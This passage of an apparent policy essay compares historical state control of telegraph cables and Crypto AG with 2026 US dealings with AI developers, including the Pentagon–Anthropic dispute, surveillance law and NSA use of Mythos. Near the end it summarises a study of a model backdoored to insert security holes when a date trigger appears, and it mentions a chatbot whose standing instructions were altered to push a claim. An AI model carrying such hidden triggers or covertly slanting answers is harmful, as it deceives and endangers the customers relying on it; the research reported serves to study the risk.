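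The June proposals do not seem to have led to a deal, since neither the White House nor OpenAI appears to have announced a transfer of shares by early December 2026. Two weeks after Trump's remarks, a Senate defence panel proposed limiting the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and creating an oversight board (Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The House bill to renew the DPA would also set rules for buying shares under that Act.

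A government stake in OpenAI like the one in Intel would add less to Washington's power than it might seem to, since the Fable 5 order worked without one. But if Washington restricted a rival developer's exports while it held shares in OpenAI, customers could not be sure that security was the reason. Foreign regulators might also treat OpenAI as a state enterprise, as Intel feared they would treat it.

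A government that owns shares in an AI developer might be gentler on foreign customers, because it would lose money by driving them away. But this protection is weak, and Britain's minority stake in Cable and Wireless did not reassure the dominions.

### Forecasts of nationalization, and arguments over it

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI systems far more capable than people would arrive within a few years, and that the US government would then bring frontier research into a single government project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. He argued that the government could not leave such a technology to start-ups or trust them to keep it from foreign spies.

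The competing forecast is soft nationalization, in which the government keeps adding controls to companies that stay private. The argument for it is mainly that a takeover would be impractical. Google's AI research, for example, would be hard to separate from the rest of a company worth trillions of dollars. The Cairo Review adds that a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and competition law that would take years to settle. If officials can get testing, priority and a veto over customers without owning a company, they have little reason to take it over.

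Events in 2026 fit the second forecast much better, but that forecast is easy to satisfy because the term can cover anything from a reporting form to a government-appointed chief executive. It also leaves open where the process stops. The Cairo Review suggests that Washington might go further if a model had openly dangerous abilities, officials discovered a major training run too late, the military depended heavily on one company, or China made a breakthrough. It also argues that Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control when it held Mythos back from the public as too dangerous.

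Some people want the government to go further now, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who argues for seizing the companies and paying their owners nothing (Ackerman 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). He sees this as an issue of sovereignty because, in his view, a few unaccountable executives hold a weapon of mass destruction. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also says that a bill Anthropic was promoting would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

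If the researcher's estimate is anywhere near right, it is hard to defend leaving the decisions to company boards. But the DPA, which Ackerman wants to use, would not work because it has included no power to requisition property since 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. State ownership would give the models to a government whose security agencies already use them, which ought to worry Ackerman, who dislikes the industry's place in the security state.

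Thierer rejects both kinds of nationalization because officials would have to choose which companies, methods and uses deserved support, and he thinks they would choose worse than a competitive market. He instead proposes taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. His case is strongest on ownership, where he can cite the US government's takeover of the telephone system in 1918. It is weaker on the dangers that motivated Ackerman, because competition rewards companies for releasing models early and a general tax would not change that.

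Under full state ownership, foreign customers could still buy from the developer, as colonies bought from Cable and Wireless after 1947, but they would be dealing with the American government and would have no independent company to trust. Soft nationalization leaves a private company in place, with its own lawyers and a commercial reason to argue for its customers, but it makes it harder for customers to tell whether the company or the government is making the decisions that affect them.

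### Would the staff stay?

The most practical objection to seizing a frontier AI developer is that the government would lose its researchers. A steel mill keeps making steel under new managers, but a frontier developer, according to jhallard, depends on a small number of researchers whose knowledge nobody has written down. Many are already rich and care more about the work than about earning more. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so they can leave for a rival at any time.

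In jhallard's scenario, an AI company obeys an order to remove its model's refusals, but its staff stop working late and the job takes twice as long. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month. Investors, who had paid for rapid growth, start to worry about politics, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees its debts in return for seats on the board. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

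The story is explicitly a thought experiment. It also assumes that one company resists while its rivals carry on as before, which makes it easy for researchers to leave. If Washington imposed the same terms on every leading American developer, a researcher who resigned in protest would have fewer places to go, since most of the world's frontier computing power is in the United States and China. Many researchers also depend on visas that the government can speed up or delay.

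Some evidence supports the objection. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it had not caught up with those rivals. This suggests that a government could not simply hire a replacement team either.

The telephone managers stayed on under federal control in 1918, and a government that took over an AI developer might also keep most of its researchers if it paid them well and didn't interfere with their work. But it would then have to accept much of what the researchers wanted, perhaps including the limits on weapons and surveillance that started the dispute.

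The reply that jhallard takes most seriously is that the government could wait for automation to shrink the staff's bargaining power, then take control more easily. Developers are trying to hand as much of their own research as possible to AI systems. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives, with machines doing most of the research, looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, which the government knows how to deal with.

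The strength of the objection also depends on what the government wants. It is strong if officials want the best model in the world two years from now. It is weaker if they want a model that already exists, since anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it, although a model loses its lead within months. It hardly applies if they only want to keep a model away from foreigners, as with the Fable 5 order, which did not depend on any researcher's goodwill.

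## Government money: cable subsidies and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government could pay a telegraph company to run its cables where the government wanted them, instead of seizing or buying the company. Britain did this with the Eastern group, which included the Eastern Telegraph Company and Eastern Extension and ran most of the cables from Britain to Africa, Asia and Australia.

### What the Eastern group received

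Some of the money was an annual subsidy. By about 1898 the Australasian colonies had paid Eastern Extension £32,400 a year for nineteen years, more than £600,000 in all. The British and Indian governments paid the group's South African company a yearly sum for a cable between Mauritius and the Seychelles, though a critic pointed out that the cable was not working at the time.

Other agreements offered protection from competitors instead of cash. In 1894 Eastern Extension laid a cable from Singapore to Hong Kong by way of Labuan, a British island off Borneo. Its agreement with the Colonial Secretary, Lord Ripon, did not mention a subsidy, but it allowed Britain to permit another cable only if it judged one necessary in the public interest. Canada and the Australian colonies had a separate right to connect themselves to Hong Kong by cable, which they would lose if they did not finish the cable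 within five years.

In March 1897 J. Denison Pender, writing for the group, asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer for much more. He offered a new cable from England to Australia by way of the Cape of Good Hope, stopping only in British territory, such as Gibraltar, Sierra Leone, St Helena and Mauritius. In return he wanted £25,000 a year from the British government for twenty years and the colonies' £32,400 a year for at least ten more, a total of at least £824,000. The Cape and Natal governments would also provide about a thousand miles of double telegraph wire between Cape Town and Durban, which the Cape's Postmaster-General valued at £12,000 a year. The British government would pay at least £50,000 for an underground line to Cornwall, and another £32,000 a year if the group built a branch to Ceylon.

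Pender's last condition was that the governments promise, for a fixed period, not to subsidise any rival line between places the group already served. Canada and the Australasian colonies were then discussing a Pacific cable, which would have been such a rival. Critics also noticed that the group's South African cables kept breaking, so the group needed a new line to the Cape anyway and was asking taxpayers to fund it.

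### Cables that touched only British soil

Pender's route suited British officials, who wanted an "all-British" line that landed only on British territory. A foreign country could censor messages on any cable that landed there, as the Spanish stations in Cuba had shown.

Campaigners for such lines wanted the state to own them. They pointed out that companies can be sold, and that nothing would stop a syndicate of German, French or American investors from buying control of the Eastern group's cables. They proposed a state-owned ring of cables around the world, which would cost between £5 million and £6 million, including almost £2 million for the Pacific cable.

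A government committee set up in November 1900 under Lord Balfour of Burleigh (not the Lord Balfour of the Azores dispute) was more cautious and strongly opposed a general state purchase of cables. It wanted every important colony and naval base to have one cable to Britain that touched only British territory or that of a friendly neutral, with a choice of other routes wherever communication in wartime was essential. Otherwise it recommended free trade in cables, with exceptions only for national, not private, reasons.

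The policy cost less because the words "friendly neutral" let Britain count some foreign landing places as safe, but it then depended on a judgment about which countries would stay friendly.

The governments paid for a state-owned Pacific cable, and the group objected to competing with its own patrons. Lord Selborne replied for the Colonial Office that Parliament did not compensate companies for competition it had authorized, unless the competition broke a public promise. In September 1899 the group's chairman, the Marquess of Tweeddale, complained that telegrams had to cross at least 2,000 miles of Australian government wires to reach his cables, and that the same governments would soon be his rivals. He offered to cut the price to 4 shillings a word at once, and to 2 shillings 6 pence by 1903 if traffic grew, in exchange for the right to deal directly with the public in Perth, Adelaide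 and Melbourne. New South Wales later gave the companies what they asked for, which infuriated supporters of the Pacific cable.

The Eastern group's cables carried anybody's telegrams, and its subsidies did not oblige it to turn away foreign customers in peacetime. The subsidies did give Britain a say in where the cables ran and, through emergency clauses in some contracts, in who would control them in a war. The group accepted favours from other governments on similar terms. Spain extended Eastern Extension's exclusive rights between Manila and Hong Kong by twenty years and gave it landing rights on other Spanish islands in the Pacific, in return for bringing the cable into the city of Manila. The company later lost its compensation claim over the Manila cable because of its Spanish concessions.

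### A contract with two limits

The Pentagon has also tried to attach conditions to its money, though it pays AI developers for a service rather than a cable route. Its dispute with Anthropic in 2026 began when the company insisted on conditions of its own. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts.

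American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 they had access to a special version, Claude Gov, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for eighteen months. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and gave Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI awards with the same maximum.

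Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov and had no technical way to block a forbidden use. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company would have had to find out some other way and then sue or end the contract.

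### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, so surveillance could be lawful and still dangerous. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

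On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, made the clause a general policy by telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. (The administration now calls the department the Department of War.) But in February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

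If both statements were sincere, neither side wanted the uses they were arguing about. But the Pentagon wanted the law and its own commanders to set the limits, and did not want a supplier to be able to sue or withdraw over how it interpreted those limits. Anthropic did not trust the law alone, because the government can reinterpret a law, and sometimes change it, without asking a supplier.

### The ultimatum

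Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or invoke the Defense Production Act against it. Judge Lin later remarked that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

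Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

President Trump responded the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, from hosting Claude for anyone. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

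Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that dropped or suspended Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about being associated with it, and that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. That was many times the $200 million ceiling of its agreement. A telegraph company that refused a subsidy's conditions lost the subsidy, but Anthropic stood to lose other customers' business as well.

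### Two designations

Hegseth used two statutes that Congress passed because it was worried about hidden flaws in imported technology. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases without the hearings that normally come before a ban on a contractor. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a similar definition, but it covers any person, not only an adversary.

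Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are hard to inspect, so the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company had demanded an approval role in military decisions, aired the dispute in the press, and questioned a use of Claude that its contract allowed.

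Much of this looked weaker in court. The "approval role" turned out to come from a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. A general might understandably not want to make that call, but it was an offer to relax the limit. The questioning was a remark one Anthropic executive had made to a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

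Anthropic also can't alter a model or switch it off once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and a new version is installed only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door and argued instead that the company could not be trusted. The government still had a reasonable worry about the next model, which Anthropic would train and the Pentagon could test but not fully understand.

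### Two courts

Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there under that Act and in California over everything else. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures before her. The administration then removed those labels and allowed federal employees to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

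In April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war (quoted in MeriTalk). Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, though civilian agencies could use it. In June the Pentagon reviewed its decision and kept it (Miller 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

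#### California, 27 August

Judge Lin's final ruling favored Anthropic on all but one of its claims, excluding those against agencies that had taken no real action against it. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She gave heavy weight to the timing, since the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for about two years while praising Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

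Judge Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition. In her view, the law was aimed at hidden sabotage, and a company that argues openly over contract terms is not an adversary. The statute also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The most obvious was to buy from another company, which she said the Pentagon had always been free to do.

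Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, responded to Judge Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A military that plans around Claude cannot change suppliers overnight, so a dispute about terms could arise at a bad moment.

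#### Washington, 25 September

The appeals court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might redesign Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The case depended on how the court read a few verbs in the 2018 Act, which covers somebody who would "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list implies bad intent. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association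 that backed Anthropic in the case, the judges cared about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". On that reading, the Act would cover a developer that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks, however good its reasons.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She used the same methods of interpretation and the Act's history to conclude that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. At the hearing in May, she had accused Hegseth of "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime.

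The majority has a point about AI, because limits trained into a model apply whether or not anyone enforces the contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Nobody thought the refusals were malicious, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the motive would matter little to a soldier who got the same refusal.

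Even so, Henderson's reading of the Act seems better. The Act uses "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggests that it means something worse than controlling one's own product. Nearly all software comes with licence terms, and if openly stated terms can count as manipulation, officials can turn an ordinary contract dispute into a finding about national security. The Pentagon could deal with unwanted refusals by testing the model and rejecting it. Anthropic's lawyer told the court much the same in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

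The two rulings concern different statutes, so the Pentagon could in principle lose under one and win under the other. Their constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, whereas the appeals court found that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

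On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of bad motive. It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case. Morse bases this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

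### What other developers agreed to

Since January, any developer signing a new AI contract with the Pentagon has faced the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns, though he was negotiating with the company at the time and had reason to make it feel alone.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that day that OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater" in a memo that leaked a few days later. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his judgment should be discounted somewhat. But he identified a real choice for developers between contractual limits and technical safeguards. A contractual limit binds the customer even where the software would comply, while a technical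 safeguard works without a lawsuit but only catches what its designers thought to block. A developer can offer the Pentagon a safeguard and still sign a clause permitting every lawful use.

Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Retired military officers and former service secretaries also supported Anthropic. However, OpenAI and Google kept their contracts, and the Pentagon still had access to AI during the dispute.

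The government did not want to go without Anthropic's models. In April the company showed officials its Mythos model, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. At the time, the government was defending in two courts its claim that Anthropic was a security risk. Claude was also in use during a war, which gave the government more reason both to want it and to resent a refusal.

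### Refusing the home state is not neutrality

The terms Anthropic defended were not neutral between states, although some of this dispute resembles a company declaring itself neutral. They protected Americans from mass surveillance but allowed the Pentagon to analyse intelligence about foreigners and attack foreign networks. To be neutral, a developer in Norland that offered its own army such terms would also have to offer Sudria's army a model that could hack Norland and was forbidden only to spy on Sudrians. Anthropic never proposed anything like this. In court it described itself as "an American company committed to U.S. national security", which was a good legal argument but little reassurance to a foreign ministry.

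The limit on autonomous weapons comes closer to equal treatment, because Anthropic could apply it to every army. But Anthropic set the limit because Claude was not yet reliable enough. A company that reasons this way might lift the limit for its own government once its models improved, and still refuse other governments.

The dispute matters to neutrality because a developer can treat governments alike only if it can refuse its own government's demands. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to compel it. The company kept its civilian business and its commercial customers, at least while the courts considered the case. But it has large revenues outside the Pentagon and a product that officials wanted. A smaller developer dependent on government contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

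If the September ruling stands, a truly neutral developer would be in more trouble than Anthropic. A developer that told the Pentagon it would do for the American military only what it did for every other military, and trained its models accordingly, would be withholding functions the Pentagon thought necessary. Because the majority's test ignores motives, explaining that it treated China's army the same way would not help its case.

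## State access to messages and data passing through private companies

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued in public about a product the government was buying. Governments also want to see what a company's other customers send through its services, but this seldom leads to a public argument because the access is meant to be kept secret from those customers.

### Censors in the cable offices

In early August 1914, Britain sent censors into the cable companies' offices as it prepared to cut Germany's cables. They worked at stations from Porthcurno in Cornwall, where many of the Eastern group's lines came ashore, to Hong Kong. The companies kept their buildings, staff and revenue, but censors had to approve each telegram before it could be sent on.

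Customers had to write in plain English or French, give full addresses and sign their names. This raised costs for merchants, who paid by the word and had used private codes to pack a sentence into a single word. Officials later allowed some published codes, which censors could look up.

The censors stopped news of troops and ships, messages that might hide a code, and business that might help Germany. Sometimes they reworded a telegram to spoil any hidden meaning. In one well-known story, perhaps invented, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

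The telegrams they let through were also useful. Officials running the blockade of Germany learned from messages about cargoes and payments which neutral firms were trading with the enemy. Codebreakers at the War Office received copies of neutral governments' telegrams, and by 1916 they were reading some of the American State Department's. Cable & Wireless' *WWI*, a short history from the company that inherited the Eastern group's business, lists censorship and listening in among the services that Eastern and Marconi gave the War Office and the Admiralty.

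The rules also covered Western Union, an American company, although the United States stayed neutral until 1917. Its Atlantic cables landed on British territory under a licence with an emergency clause. The company complained to the State Department, and the American embassy took the matter to the Foreign Office on 17 August. Western Union wanted the censors to stop insisting on full addresses and signatures, and to let people ask what had happened to telegrams that never arrived.

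*The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* (Page, 1914) relays to Washington a reply on telegram censorship from the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Grey wrote that censors had to see at a glance who was writing to whom, though they already excused "really well-known firms" from giving full details. He refused to allow enquiries about stopped telegrams because they would make the censorship less useful.

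The ban on enquiries probably hurt customers more than the rule about addresses. Customers who did not know whether Britain had stopped a telegram could not tell whether to send it another way. Western Union gained almost nothing from the support of its neutral home state, because its cables still ended in Britain.

### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, wanted to offer Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war. Mexico would get money and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He needed to send the offer through his ambassador in Washington, but Germany no longer had an Atlantic cable.

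President Wilson had let the Germans send coded messages over the American government's diplomatic line to help with peace talks. On 16 January German officials handed the coded telegram to the American embassy in Berlin. It went through Copenhagen and London to Washington, and British naval codebreakers copied it on the way and decoded part of it.

The British could hardly show Washington a message they had taken from an American diplomatic cable. They knew that the German ambassador would have to forward it to Mexico, so they obtained a copy of the forwarded version from the telegraph office in Mexico City. That copy was in an older code that they could read more fully, and using it hid their interception of the American cable.

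The State Department then looked for its own copy in Western Union's files in Washington. The company at first refused because the law protected telegrams, but its president, Newcomb Carlton, relented. Newspapers published the telegram on 1 March, and Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine. The United States declared war in April, though German submarine attacks on its ships contributed at least as much to that decision as the telegram did.

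Zimmermann sent his telegram over an American diplomatic line that ran through Britain, which was at war with Germany. The United States let him use the line, but Britain was secretly reading the traffic on it, including the messages of the Americans, with whom it was on friendly terms. Western Union played a smaller role, but one more typical of how states obtain messages from private companies. It held a copy of the telegram, the US government wanted it, and the company soon gave up its legal objection.

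Both governments kept their access in peacetime. Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1920 let ministers order companies to hand over telegrams sent to or from places abroad. In the United States, from 1945 to 1975, Western Union and two other companies gave copies of international telegrams to military codebreakers, and later to the National Security Agency (NSA), without warrants. Senate investigators exposed the arrangement, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a special court to approve or reject such surveillance.

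### Data abroad and the CLOUD Act

American police and prosecutors can now obtain data that an American company stores in another country. In 2013 prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress overrode that ruling in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the CLOUD Act.

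To read the contents of an account, American investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must be persuaded that the account probably holds evidence of a crime. The company must then hand over whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. The CLOUD Act kept the warrant requirement but ended the argument that a warrant does not reach data stored abroad, so a developer cannot protect foreign customers from American warrants by building a data centre in their country.

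A company can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the order if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and obeying would probably break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The judge may or may not weigh the laws of countries without one.

In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never reach American authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

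### Section 702

Intelligence agencies have a broader power under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It applies to non-Americans whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how it works.

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, which describes how agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep and search what they have collected. The surveillance court, which sits in secret, reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then choose targets without a court order for each one and direct communications providers to help. A provider can challenge a directive before the court. If the provider loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt.

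Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official statistics cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In a fact sheet defending the law, House Intelligence Committee Democrats describe them as "spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders, and hackers". The legal test is broader than that list because foreign intelligence includes information about foreign affairs, so a trade negotiator who has done nothing wrong could qualify as a target.

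An AI developer probably counts as a provider, since the law's definition includes companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Congress widened the definition again in 2024. Goitein (2026), a critic of the law at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies. Directives to providers are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI developer has received one.

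#### What changed in 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by early December. Little has changed for providers so far, because the court reportedly approved a new certification in March, and under the law existing directives stay in force until they run out. Companies that obey them also keep their protection against lawsuits. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day of collection as 17 March 2027.

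If Congress does nothing by then, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. That would help foreign businesses and private individuals much more than a foreign ministry, which is plainly part of a foreign power.

The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics insist on a warrant requirement for searches for Americans' messages in the collected data, which would not help a ministry in Paris or Jakarta. China's intelligence law gives foreign customers no better protection, so switching to a Chinese supplier would mostly change which government could ask for their data.

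### What an AI developer holds

The State Department knew in 1917 that telegraph companies kept copies of telegrams for a time. But a telegram was a short, finished message, while a conversation with a model can include uploaded documents, abandoned drafts and questions the customer would not ask a colleague. The developer may hold months of these conversations under one account name.

A court can override a company's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. The order lasted until September. It did not cover business customers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing, which suggests that not keeping data protects customers better than promising to delete it later.

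Encryption, the usual answer to this problem, works less well for AI. The messaging service Signal cannot read its users' messages, and in response to a subpoena in October 2026 it could supply only the date an account was created and when it last connected. While a hosted model is answering a question, however, the text has to be in readable form on machines that the developer or its cloud provider runs. Special hardware can keep the operator's staff from seeing the text, but the customer then has to trust the hardware and the software on it.

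Developers also search conversations automatically for signs of misuse, such as attempts to write malware. The British censors had to read telegrams one at a time, but a filter can check every conversation, and adding a subject to its list takes little work. American developers already share some of their findings with officials, as Anthropic agreed to do when Washington lifted the Fable 5 order.

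A developer can also change what the model answers. In May 2025 the Grok chatbot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without permission. The change affected users everywhere within hours, and they noticed only because the answers were so odd.

A government that wanted to mislead a foreign customer would probably make a subtle change, such as giving slightly worse advice on one negotiation or putting a small flaw in code. The person who received the altered telegram could write back and ask whether father was dead or deceased, but a customer has no original version of a model's answer to ask for. The CLOUD Act and Section 702 let the US government obtain data, not change answers, so it would need another legal basis or a willing company. No public evidence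 shows that it has secretly ordered a developer to alter a model's answers, though a customer would have great difficulty finding out if it had.

### Crypto AG

Basing a developer in a neutral country may not avoid these problems. Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland, sold machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages to more than 120 countries. Many of them preferred it because it was Swiss, and wrongly believed this would protect them from such problems.

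In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG for about $5.75 million, through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had its machines designed so that their codebreakers could read the messages of customers including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments. Most employees did not know this, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months. The BND sold its share soon afterwards, but the CIA kept its stake until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020.

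Swiss neutrality didn't protect the customers. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the Swiss intelligence service had known about the foreign owners since 1993 and later benefited from the arrangement. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company's Western connections, which were a better indication of the risk than its location in Switzerland.

An AI developer in Zug could have hidden owners, as Crypto AG did, or could depend openly on American investors, chips and cloud providers. Customers would need to know who owns it, who funds it and who can alter its models, and even then they might miss a deliberate flaw. Crypto AG's customers kept its machines in their own buildings, and most still did not find the weakness. In 2024 researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert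 security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A ministry that downloaded the weights of such a model would still have to guess what triggers the flaw.

### Reports that the NSA uses Mythos

The NSA is also a customer of AI developers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the agency was using an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had cut the company off. Axios relied on two unnamed sources and did not know how the agency was using the model. Most other organisations with access were using it to check their own systems for flaws. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

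Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) describes a June report in the Financial Times, whose sources said that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, adapting the model to specialised tasks. The sources did not know whether the engineers had helped with live operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the same report more cautiously, saying that the agency was exploring offensive use after testing its own systems and then Microsoft's.

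The New York Times reported on 16 August that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, to test American military networks and to look for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran (summarised in Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*).

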